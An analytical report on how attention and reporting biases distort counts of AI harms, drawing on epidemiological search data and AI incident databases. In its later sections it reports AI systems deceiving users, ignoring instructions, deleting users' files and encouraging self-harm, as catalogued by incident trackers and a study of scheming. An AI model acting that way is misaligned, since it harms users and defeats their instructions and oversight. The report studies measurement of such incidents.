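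|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 19,049 | 47,541 | 2.5 |
| 2013–14 | 16,574 | 25,039 | 1.5 |
| 2014–15 | 19,940 | 21,918 | 1.1 |

Views per visit fell by more than half, while the number of visits ended slightly higher than it began. The decline resembles novelty decay, although flu was hardly a new subject in 2012. Heavy coverage that winter probably inflated the views in the first row, so the later fall may partly be a return to normal. That cannot explain the whole decline, because views fell again in 2014–15 while visits rose by a fifth. Readers may have found their answers elsewhere by then, and visit counts also depend on how many clinics report to the CDC, which varies from week to week. Whatever the cause, an estimate of flu visits based on pageviews and the 2012–13 ratio would have missed more than half of them two years later.

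### Zika, a disease few Americans had heard of

Zika is a better test than flu of how novelty affects a signal, because it was new to most Americans in 2016, whereas flu returns every year and most people already know what it is. Mosquitoes carry the Zika virus, which can cause severe birth defects.

Tizzoni, Panisson and colleagues used unpublished Wikimedia Foundation data on readers' locations to count US views of 128 Zika-related pages in many languages throughout 2016 (*The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States*, 2020). They compared these views with 112,706 online news articles from GDELT, 23,855 mentions of Zika on television and the CDC's weekly case counts.

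Pageviews had a correlation of 0.80 with television coverage and 0.74 with online news. Their correlation with cases was −0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero. Views peaked at the start of February, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency and the US had only a few imported cases. A smaller peak came in August with the Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. Cases climbed through the spring and summer and peaked around the end of August, but views never returned to their February level.

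Wikipedia views about Zika rose and fell with the national total in every state (a correlation of at least 0.88), even though the mosquitoes live mainly in the South. But the amount of reading did reflect local danger. Relative to overall use of Wikipedia, it was highest in cities on Florida's east coast, where the risk was real.

Tizzoni and colleagues also tried to predict weekly views in each state:

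| Information used | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Zika cases in the state | −0.40 |
| Online news | 0.52 |
| Television | 0.61 |
| Both kinds of news | 0.63 |
| Both, plus coverage in earlier weeks | 0.76 |

A negative value means that the prediction was worse than always guessing the average. Adding earlier coverage improved the prediction because it influenced readers for about two weeks. Views also declined faster than coverage. Tizzoni and colleagues think this is because an encyclopedia article changes little, so people who have read it have no reason to return until something new happens.

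News coverage and pageviews moved together so closely that tests of which came first found no clear direction. News may have driven reading, or both may have been responding to the same announcements. The first wave of attention was about harm that might come. The fall after February could be habituation, but it may also partly reflect a correct judgement by most Americans that they were not in much danger.

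### COVID-19 and the fading of later waves

Public attention to COVID-19 fell even though the danger was real for nearly everyone. *Collective response to the media coverage of COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues, 2020) covers Italy, the UK, the US and Canada from February to mid-May 2020, using about 228,000 news articles, 13,000 news videos, 3.8 million Reddit comments and 278 million Wikipedia page views. In all four countries, comments and page views peaked before news coverage and cases did, then dropped sharply while coverage and cases stayed high.

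News volume followed cases closely during those months, unlike in the Zika epidemic. For a short time at least, the number of articles would have tracked the pandemic better than the number of readers. News coverage and reading can evidently diverge from events at different rates, so finding novelty decay in one does not show that it exists in the other.

Gozzi and colleagues compared three models of public attention. The model based only on cases did worst in every country, the one based on current news did better, and the one that added a weighted sum of past news did best. The weight on past news was negative everywhere, between −0.40 and −0.48 for Reddit, which means the same amount of news drew fewer comments if there had already been a lot of it in the previous weeks. This is a direct estimate of saturation, but three months of data cannot show whether attention would recover in a later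 wave.

The agreement between countries is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wikipedia does not publish daily views of an article by country, so Gozzi and colleagues divided the views of English articles according to each country's share of monthly traffic. The Wikipedia curves for the UK, the US and Canada are therefore largely the same curve at different heights. The Reddit data do not have this problem, but they cover only users who had mentioned where they lived.

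Two studies of Google searches covered the later waves. *Public interest trends for Covid-19 and alignment with the disease trajectory* (Ziakas and Mylonakis, 2023) tracked the search index for "coronavirus" and "covid" in the US and five European countries from January 2020 to November 2022. Searches peaked in March 2020 and fell below 20 percent of the peak within three months. They stayed around that level until the end of 2021, when the omicron variant caused a brief rise, and then settled at about 10 percent. *Public interest trends for COVID-19 and pandemic trajectory* (Ziakas and Mylonakis, 2024) found almost the same curve in every US state.

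Even so, both studies report that searches resembled the course of the pandemic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between searches and deaths ranged from 0.60 in Germany to 0.79 in the UK, with a median of 0.78 for US states. The similarity with recorded cases was usually a little lower, with a state median of 0.74. Each score covers the whole period rather than a single wave. The method stretches the time axis by up to eight weeks to line up the shapes of two curves, so the scores are not correlations, and a signal can score well even if it is early or late. It can also score well while badly underestimating peaks, as Ziakas and Mylonakis found in the states they examined most closely. In the winter of 2020–21, searches rose one to eight weeks before deaths peaked, which made them of some use as a warning, but their height was a poor guide to how many people would die.

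It is hard to say how much of the decline was novelty decay, because the official counts also changed. Tests were scarce in March 2020, so many infections went unrecorded, and attention per recorded case overstates attention per infection. By 2022, home tests had made the case counts unreliable again, while vaccines, treatments and earlier infections had made the average case less deadly. Attention per unit of H clearly fell if H stands for infections, but some of that fall was justified if H stands for the danger an infection posed. Deaths are a better measure, since the CDC estimates that official records captured about three quarters of them but only a quarter of infections. Searches per death were still lower in the later waves.

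### Searching from experience and searching from curiosity

The word "coronavirus" is something anyone might search for after watching the news. A search such as "I can't smell" is more likely to come from a person who woke up that morning unable to smell the coffee. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in one week the two queries draw these searches:

| | From sick people | From curious people | Total |
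|---|---|---|---|
| "coronavirus" | 500 | 50,000 | 50,500 |
| "I can't smell" | 100 | 10 | 110 |

A few months later, cases have doubled and general curiosity about the disease has halved. Searches for "coronavirus" fall by nearly half, to 26,000, because the additional sick people add far fewer searches than are lost as other readers lose interest. Searches for "I can't smell" rise 86 percent, to 205, because the disease is still new to each person who catches it, even though the wider public may be tired of it.

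*The evolution of the COVID-19 pandemic through the lens of google searches* (Marty, Ramos-Maqueda and colleagues, 2023) compared Google searches with reported cases in up to 221 countries and territories. "Loss of smell" and "loss of taste" were among the terms that tracked cases most closely in 2020 and 2021. In 2020, searches for them typically ran 11 days ahead of reported cases. That lead later shrank to between three and six days, perhaps because testing had improved.

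In 2022, the median correlation between searches for "loss of smell" and cases dropped to nearly zero. In South Africa, these searches had followed the first three waves closely but barely rose in the waves after omicron appeared. Omicron was less likely to take away people's sense of smell, so boredom is an unlikely cause of the drop. The correlation for the more general "COVID symptoms" declined much less. A quarter of countries had a correlation of at least 0.30 in 2020, 0.29 in 2021 and 0.27 in 2022, although it fell in the second half of 2022. In a few countries the correlation was above 0.8, but in most places even the best queries followed cases only loosely.

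More surprisingly, the correlation between searches for "coronavirus" and cases was negative in most countries in 2020 and positive in 2021 and 2022. Marty and colleagues suspect that global news drove the early searches, when most countries had few cases, while later searches had more to do with local outbreaks and personal experience. If so, the signal became better at showing whether cases were rising or falling as the novelty wore off, because the smaller movements that remained followed real waves. The level of searching had still changed so much that a value of 20 in 2022 did not mean the same thing as in 2020.

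The same contrast appears between searches for colds and searches for asthma. Sousa-Pinto, Halonen and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Asthma Hospitalizations for the Common Cold Using Google Trends*, tested whether searches about colds, a major trigger of asthma attacks, could predict hospital admissions for asthma. After they removed long-term trends, the correlations between searches and admissions for 2012 to 2016 were about 0.8 in Spain and Brazil, around 0.7 in Portugal and between 0.3 and 0.5 in Finland and Norway. When they forecast a further year of admissions with the help of searches, the weekly forecasts were off by 12 percent on average in Spain and by about a third in Norway. Searches for "asthma" itself are less useful because they mostly reflect large outbreaks and bursts of media coverage. Searches for colds track illness more closely, probably because colds are rarely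 in the news.

News also affects symptom searches, however. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* (Cai and Sousa-Pinto, 2022) used four years of data to forecast US searches for flu and for cough, fever, sore throat and difficulty breathing. In the 13 weeks after the country's first COVID-19 case, flu searches and symptom searches rose above the expected range in the same six weeks. Many of the people searching were presumably healthy and wanted to know what to look out for. Over the whole year, the correlation between flu searches and the CDC's figures dropped to 0.64, from 0.90 the year before. It had been between 0.75 and 0.90 in the four years before the pandemic, with no sign of a decline, so searches about an old and familiar subject can remain a usable signal for years.

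A query can also come from experience and still be the wrong one to track. In 2009, "symptoms of bronchitis" failed as a flu signal while "symptoms of flu" kept working, though sick people presumably typed both. The most direct way to find out who is behind a query is to ask. *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* used a panel of 20,000 internet users to survey one group who had made flu-related searches or visited flu-related pages, and another who had done neither.

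### What carries over to AI harms

A sudden jump in searches about an AI harm may be a useful alarm, as it was for flu. But the largest wave of interest in Zika followed an official alert, when there was little disease in the country. A prominent warning about an AI hazard could easily cause a similar jump before anyone has been hurt. Almost any later level of interest then looks like indifference compared with the first wave, which came in February 2016 for Zika and March 2020 for COVID-19.

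Finding the right queries will be harder. Some victims of AI probably search much as a patient with a new symptom does. A teenager who discovers a fake nude image of herself may search for how to get it removed, even if the public is tired of reading about deepfakes. But there are far fewer such victims than flu patients, and Google shows rare queries as zero. Many other people never learn that AI was involved, for instance when an automated system wrongly rejects their application. Someone who has lost money to a cloned voice will want to know whether the bank can refund it, just like any other fraud victim. Like a search for "fever", such a search comes from real experience but does not identify the cause.

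Most AI harms also lack a weekly count to check search data against. Google Flu Trends' error in the winter of 2012–13 was discovered within months because the CDC kept publishing its own flu figures. A chart of searches for "deepfake" could be wrong by the same factor for years without anyone being able to tell.

Finally, flu is seasonal, unlike AI harms. A flu signal can have a high correlation just by rising in winter and falling in summer, and most of the tests measure that seasonal match. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues removed the long-term trend before they compared searches with admissions, McIver and Brownstein gave every year its own level, and Cai and Sousa-Pinto calculated a separate correlation for each year. With AI, people mostly want to know whether there is more harm than there was a few years ago. In the only two comparisons of that sort in the flu data, Google's excess more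 than tripled and Wikipedia views per visit fell by half within three years.

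## How news coverage becomes a count of AI incidents

Epidemiologists could check Google's flu estimates against patient counts from clinics. For most AI harms, the closest equivalent is a public incident database. The two best known, the AIID and the OECD's AIM, draw mainly on news reports, so their totals reflect the volume of media coverage more than the number of harms. Each database also introduces distortions through the way it turns articles into entries.

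### From an event to an entry

Suppose a fraudster phones a woman using a clone of her grandson's voice, and she sends him £3,000. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event like this must pass before it becomes a database entry. The woman has to discover the fraud (detection), for example by phoning her real grandson. Someone has to realise that the voice came from software and not from a good mimic (attribution). The bank or the police have to make and keep a record (recording), and the record has to reach someone who will report it, such as a local journalist (disclosure). A database contributor or a news-scanning program has to find the article (capture), and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

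An event's reporting propensity, the chance that it is noticed and recorded, is the product of its chances of passing each filter. Because the chances multiply, lowering each of the six by a tenth lowers the reporting propensity by almost half (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

These invented pass rates compare a scam from the first year of voice cloning with an identical one a few years later:

| Filter | New kind of scam | Familiar kind of scam |
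|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 80% |
| Attribution | 50% | 70% |
| Recording | 80% | 80% |
| Disclosure | 50% | 10% |
| Capture | 80% | 50% |
| Scope | 90% | 90% |
| **All six** | **11.5%** | **2.0%** |

Novelty affects three of the rows. Attribution improves with time because more victims and police officers have heard of cloned voices. Disclosure gets much worse because the press has lost interest. Capture also gets worse if contributors skip stories that resemble ones they have already submitted. With these numbers, voice-cloning scams could become more than five times as common without any increase in the number of entries. If attribution alone had changed, the reporting propensity would have risen from 11.5 to 16 percent, and entries would have grown faster than the scams themselves.

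The filters also favour some kinds of harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to get through if it is sudden, dramatic and novel, has an articulate English-speaking victim, and is obviously linked to AI. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever names the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, points to a similar gap for harms that build up slowly. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

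This kind of bias makes comparisons between different harms unreliable, but it distorts a trend only if the bias or the mix of harms changes. If AI harm shifted from car crashes towards emotional dependence, the number of entries could fall even though people were worse off.

### Human editors and automatic clustering

The AIID relies on contributors to submit articles and on editors to merge all the reports about one event into a single incident. In October 2025 the database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), an average of between four and five reports per incident. Merging protects the count from the most obvious effect of publicity, because a crash covered by a hundred newspapers still counts as one incident.

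The count depends on a small group of readers. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. Most submit what they happen to come across in the news, although some also use keyword alerts and searches.

The count also depends on the editors' time. They had worked through much of an initial backlog by around November 2024, according to *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's regular summary of new entries (Atherton, 2025). The AIID added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and the roundup for that period mentions concentrated searches of Balkan news for cases the database had missed (Atherton, 2026). The largest category was scams using synthetic media, with 22 entries. Nine of those concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, and at least eight of the nine date from 2023 to 2025. A chart of entries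 by date added would show these searches as a burst of fraud in spring 2026.

Plotting incidents by the date they happened avoids that error, but the count for the most recent period is always too low because reports can lag behind events by days or months.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the automated process AIM has used since November 2024. It starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day carry a tag for an AI-related concept such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". A small language model discards those it classifies as irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each cluster takes the most common label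 among its articles. Finally, a model compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and determines whether to merge them.

Familiarity could affect this process at the first step. If reporters stop mentioning AI in stories about routine scams, the clusters of those stories will no longer carry an AI tag, and no later step can recover them.

AIM collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death that leads to a news report in May, a lawsuit in August and a settlement in January may therefore count as three incidents. Lawsuits and inquiries can keep a story in the news for years, so AIM partly measures how long the press stays interested.

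AIM also records composite stories, which describe a pattern of harm rather than a single event. It has two entries titled *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), one from April and one from July. The July entry combines $893 million of losses in the US, £1.28 billion of fraud in the UK and gambling fraud in Africa.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much duplicates and composites matter. They searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the US:

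| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM, individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |

The other six AIID entries for 2025 were three safety tests and three composites. AIM's 77 entries contained three identifiable cases, which harmed four people. The number of AIM entries had increased almost tenfold, while the number of identifiable cases had tripled from one to three.

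The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts each entry as one incident or hazard, but the entries vary widely. In one incident listed in November 2026, Anthropic's chatbot Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. Other incidents included the Australian airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs and a survey of American workers whom employers had replaced with AI and then asked back. The hazards included a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

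The two databases also differ greatly in size. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them in 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 10 November, AIM's total had reached about 18,935. The OECD's methodology page lists AIM's intake as around 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. At the lower rate, AIM would add about 300 entries a month, whereas the AIID recorded 346 in all of 2025, according to TechRound.

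Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates gives a reasonable lower bound for most of them. That is a sensible use of the total, but an increase in the total doesn't show that harm increased. The count can rise from 8 to 77 because there was more harm or because there were more lawsuits about the same harm.

### Falling shares and rising counts

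In February 2026, the OECD published its own analysis of AIM, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. The paper sorts the entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that "proportional media coverage" grows for some themes, rises and falls for others, and declines for a third group.

A theme's share of news reports can fall merely because other themes draw more reports. The mix of incidents in the AIID has shifted in a similar way. TIME reports that self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved before 2023, but that incidents involving deepfake videos have since outnumbered all three combined. This could have happened without any fall in the number of people hit by self-driving cars.

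A share also depends on the denominator, and the OECD uses more than one. Besides each theme's share of incidents, it publishes incidents as a share of all AI news events. With invented figures for two years:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI news events | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Self-driving incidents | 20 | 32 |
| Incidents as a share of AI news | 2% | 1.6% |
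| Self-driving share of incidents | 20% | 8% |

Both shares have fallen, one by more than half, even though there are four times as many incidents as before and 60 percent more incidents involving self-driving cars.

The OECD has described the first of these shares in two ways that seem to conflict. In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but that their rate relative to AI events "remains stable". On AIM's front page in November 2026, it wrote that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". Both statements use AI news events as the denominator, so that can't explain the difference. The share may have fallen after January, or the statements may cover different periods, since a slow decline can look stable over a short one. The OECD has also been reclassifying events from before November 2024, which it originally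 classified with an older method, and this can change the starting point of any comparison.

More importantly, both statements report that the incident count has risen while incidents' share of AI news has not. If incidents always made up 1 percent of AI news, the incident count would be the volume of AI news divided by 100. It would rise whenever product launches or arguments about an investment bubble produced more AI news. A rising count with a flat share is therefore weak evidence that harm is growing.

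A falling share is equally weak evidence that AI is getting safer, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. Measuring harm per use would require dividing the number of incidents by something like conversations or miles driven. If AI news grew faster than AI use, the share could fall even as each use became more dangerous.

### Fashion and routine

Changes in public interest can raise or lower an incident count. When AI is in fashion, journalists look for stories about it and contributors submit more of them. Once a type of failure has become routine, novelty decay lowers the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, identifies both biases in the AIID and suggests, without measuring it, that "underreporting heavily dominates".

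The AI Incident Database's analysis of AI journalism offers some evidence that fashion affects coverage. It describes a surge of attention to ChatGPT that spread to other language models, deepfakes and image generators. But use of these tools was also growing quickly, so the surge alone does not show that reports grew faster than harm.

The self-harm cases allow a rough test. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of how many people use chatbots to estimate how many US conversations involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Their estimate rose by a factor of 1.7, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, matching entries in the AIID rose sixfold and individual cases threefold. The AIID had one entry for every 1.2 million such conversations in 2024 and one for every 330,000 in 2025.

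So underreporting was enormous in both years, but it was shrinking. Lawsuits and a run of prominent cases had made chatbots and suicide a major news subject, and attention per unit of harm apparently rose. The estimate is fragile because it assumes all chatbots respond as ChatGPT does. A suicide that reaches the courts is also very different from a bad answer in a chat, and there were very few cases. Still, the result is evidence against the suspicion in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, at least for a harm that the press had only recently discovered.

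The common argument that databases miss nearly all AI harm is plausible, but it doesn't establish novelty decay, which requires the missing share to grow over time. A database that always missed 99 percent of harms would still show the correct trend.

According to TIME, the AI Incident Database (AIID) received fewer reports of AI discrimination and AI-generated misinformation in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Algorithmic discrimination was an old subject by then, so a loss of interest could explain the decline. But there may also have been less discrimination, or contributors may have been busy with deepfakes, and it is impossible to tell which from the database.

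A count can also stop tracking a growing harm even when no one has lost interest in it. TIME cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. The AIID's main record of this is a single incident. Another entry covers an investment scam that defrauded 5,000 Swedes. When a harm happens one victim at a time, each case can get its own entry. But the press covers a mass harm as one story and the editors record it as one incident, so the number of entries per victim falls sharply just as the harm becomes most serious.

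On present evidence, news coverage doesn't bias the count of AI incidents in the same direction for every subject. The count is probably too high for subjects the press has just discovered, because they are in fashion. A plausible guess is that it is too low for older subjects, whose incidents have become routine and get less coverage, but testing this would require comparing the entries with records that don't depend on the news. Mandatory crash reports make that comparison possible for self-driving cars.

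### How a blog post became a study

News outlets also report on incident databases, and the deepfake scare of February 2026 shows how a count can change when they do. On 2 February the AIID published a blog post, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), about the 108 incidents it had added since the start of November. Atherton called impersonation for profit the "largest, most repetitive thread" of the batch, wrote that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model", and described deepfakes as the front end of an "industrial fraud stack".

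The post was a reader's guide to new entries. It did not estimate how common deepfake fraud was or how fast it was growing, and one batch of entries would not have been enough to do so. According to the dates in its list, 45 of the 108 incidents had happened before November 2025, one of them in 2020. Atherton cites 18 of the entries as examples of impersonation scams, and perhaps ten others are also impersonation scams, judging by their titles.

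That month the Guardian covered the analysis in an article by Aisha Down, with a headline that presented the blog post as a study. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) attributed the claim that the fraud had "gone industrial" to "a study by the AI Incident Database". Nawrocki (2026), in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, reported that the database had documented more than a hundred deepfake incidents in the period. But the 108 entries include incidents that did not involve deepfakes, such as a Waymo robotaxi that killed a cat, a tax chatbot that gave wrong advice and a surveillance system that mistook a clarinet for a gun. Nawrocki also described investment scams as the fastest-growing use of deepfakes, although the post had only called such scams the largest group.

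Atherton's conclusion may well be right, since there are other reasons to think that deepfake fraud has grown. But the headlines look like independent confirmation of the news stories from which the database was built. A reader who sees local reports of deepfake scams, a database full of them and then a national newspaper citing a "study" may think there are three pieces of evidence, when the only one is the original local reporting.

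Such coverage can also raise later counts. Reporters who have read about industrial deepfake fraud are more likely to ask the police whether AI was involved in a local case, and contributors are more likely to recognise the story as one for the database. In his next summary, Atherton noted the Guardian article and explained that deepfake scams are prominent among new entries because they "remain prominent in reporting". The number of entries the February headlines produced is unknown. According to Atherton's August summary (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), the AIID added 109 incidents in the three months after the post and 148 in the next three, but those totals cover every kind of harm and reflect the editors' own searches.

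### Counting posts instead of articles

One way to avoid relying on news coverage is to collect reports directly from the people who experience incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory does this for incidents in which AI systems deceive their users or act against instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute.

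For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that combined the name of an AI system with words suggestive of scheming, which they define as a system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. They kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, because these might contain a transcript of what the system had done. After a first screening, they scored each report out of nine for the strength of its evidence, kept those with at least five points and merged reports of the same incident. From 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, they obtained 698 incidents. Many of these involved "scheming-related" behaviour that fell short of full scheming, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

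Collecting incidents from online posts solves some of the problems of a news-based database. A programmer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files can post a screenshot within minutes, and no editor has to find the story interesting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also checked whether growing interest in the subject could explain the rise in incidents, a check the news databases lack. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. If growing interest were the whole explanation, the two should have risen by similar amounts.

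The check does not account for possible growth in the use of agents. Agents that can edit files and run commands have many more chances to disobey than a chatbot that only answers questions, so if more people started using them that winter, incidents would rise even if each agent behaved as well as before. General discussion of scheming also does not show how willing people are to post their own mishaps.

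The count has kept rising. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News outlets reported the jump under headlines such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). As with searches, a sudden jump is better evidence of a real increase in incidents than a rise over several years. But one popular new agent, or one widely shared story that prompts others to post their own, could also cause a sudden jump.

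Eastern Eye explains that someone must notice an incident, recognise that it matters and report it publicly before it can be counted, and that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. The Observatory thinks it undercounts incidents because of these requirements. It also cautions that the spread of AI tools and people's willingness to talk about problems affect its figures, as reported in InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). Novelty decay could also reduce the count, because a developer may post a screenshot the first time an agent ignores an instruction, but by the twentieth time may just restore any affected files and carry on.

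AIM lists the Observatory's July count as one AI incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). It lists the earlier study of nearly 700 cases as another, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). These two entries cover about 1,000 cases, while three cases of self-harm had accounted for dozens of entries.

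## Official and company records, and what distorts them

Finding out whether interest in an AI harm has faded requires comparing that interest with a count of cases that doesn't depend on it. Few records are completely independent of interest, because somebody usually has to notice an event and decide that it is worth reporting. But some records depend much less on that decision than others.

### Five kinds of record

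This table starts with the records that leave the least to choice:

| Record | What creates an entry | Who decides | Denominator | What can shift the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Someone uses the system | Nobody, though the company chooses what to keep and publish | Yes, total use | A new definition of "active user" |
| Surveys | A researcher asks | The person answering | Yes, the number of people asked | New wording |
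| Mandatory reports | An event crosses a legal threshold | The company, which risks a penalty | Sometimes, such as miles driven | A change in the law |
| Platform reports | Software or a moderator finds something | The platform | Rarely | Better detection |
| Complaints | A victim comes forward | The victim | Rarely | Publicity or an easier form |

The records are not ordered by usefulness. A usage log, for example, can count almost every conversation with a chatbot without showing how many caused harm.

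Rising prices can also make a fixed reporting threshold easier to meet. If the law requires a report for any crash that causes more than $1,000 of damage, more crashes qualify each year as repairs get more expensive. The number of reports a platform files also depends on how thoroughly it searches. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they know about but not to search for it, so a company that installs a better scanner will report more even if its users' behavior doesn't change.

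The number of recorded events, R, is the reporting propensity, p, times the amount of harm:

R = p × H

This has the same form as the equation for attention, A = c × H + N. If N is zero, dividing attention by recorded events cancels out the harm and gives c ÷ p, so a change in p can look like a change in public interest. For example, if a new online form doubles the share of fraud victims who complain, searches per complaint will halve even though public interest hasn't changed.

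The problem is worse if public interest and reporting fade together. Suppose scams rise from 10,000 to 40,000 a year, while the share of victims who complain falls from 8 to 2 percent. The agency receives 800 complaints in both years. If searches per scam have also fallen by three quarters, the search index is flat too. Because the two measures agree, the number of scams seems steady when it has quadrupled.

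### New drugs and old ones

Regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects since the 1960s, so drug safety is a good place to look for novelty decay in official records. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how British reports about a new anti-inflammatory painkiller rose until about the end of its second year on the market, then declined even though doctors kept prescribing it. Researchers now call this the Weber effect.

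Doctors may have got used to the drugs, but there are other explanations. The first patients to receive a new drug are often people who did badly on older ones, and they may do badly on the new one too. The British regulator also asks doctors to report every suspected reaction to a new drug but only serious reactions to an established one, so the rules produce some decline in reports.

The peak is mostly missing from newer American data. In 2014, Hoffman and colleagues examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, and found that reports for most of the drugs did not follow Weber's curve. One likely reason is that manufacturers submit most of these reports, and the law requires them to pass on the side effects they learn of, whether or not people are still interested in the drug. But the absence of a peak doesn't prove that p stayed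 constant. If three times as many patients take a drug and each side effect is half as likely to be reported, the number of reports still rises by half.

Publicity can increase the number of reports, which is called stimulated reporting. Hoffman and colleagues tested for it in a second study from 2014, which compared reports on 100 drugs before and after an FDA safety alert. As a control, they made the same comparison for sham alerts, which the FDA never issued. In the short term, reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. Without the control, the 21 increases could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the alerts.

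A scare in the national media can increase reports far more. In 2007, the maker of a thyroid tablet sold in New Zealand changed its inactive ingredients but kept the same active ingredient. The authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years and received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, about 2,000 times the earlier rate, according to Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009) in *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare*. Faasse and colleagues later found that reports increased after television coverage, particularly reports of the symptoms that the programmes had mentioned. Some patients may still have reacted badly to the new version.

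Most drug side effects never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent went unreported. A constant share would not distort the trend, but even a small change can distort it greatly. If the share fell from 94 to 88 percent, reports would double even if the number of side effects stayed the same.

### Which fraud victims complain

Fraud victims rarely complain to the authorities either. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and found that only 4.8 percent of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. In a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, about 14 percent of financial fraud victims had reported it to the police. The surveys define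 fraud differently, and the FTC's also cover products such as worthless weight-loss pills, so the figures don't show that victims prefer the police.

The Office for National Statistics has estimated that fewer than one in seven frauds in England and Wales reach the police or the national reporting centre. Many other victims presumably tell only their bank, which can refund them.

People who lose a lot of money to fraud are probably more likely to report it, but nobody knows how much more likely, so total losses are hard to estimate. Older Americans reported losing about $1.9 billion to fraud in 2023. The FTC estimated that they actually lost between $7.1 billion and $61.5 billion, depending largely on how many of the big losses went unreported.

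Surveys are the usual way to estimate p for fraud, and repeating them would show whether p has changed. They work less well for fraud committed with AI, because victims may not know that AI was involved.

### What the law requires AI companies to report

Mandatory reports could avoid some of these problems, since companies must still file them after the public loses interest. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report any serious incident to the national authority. Serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a disruption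 of critical infrastructure.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that these reports go to the authorities, not the public. Researchers could compare them with searches or news coverage only if the authorities published at least a count.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public, according to Brookings. The threshold is high. Broadly, an incident counts if:

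- someone dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model, or because someone stole or tampered with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm; or
- a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

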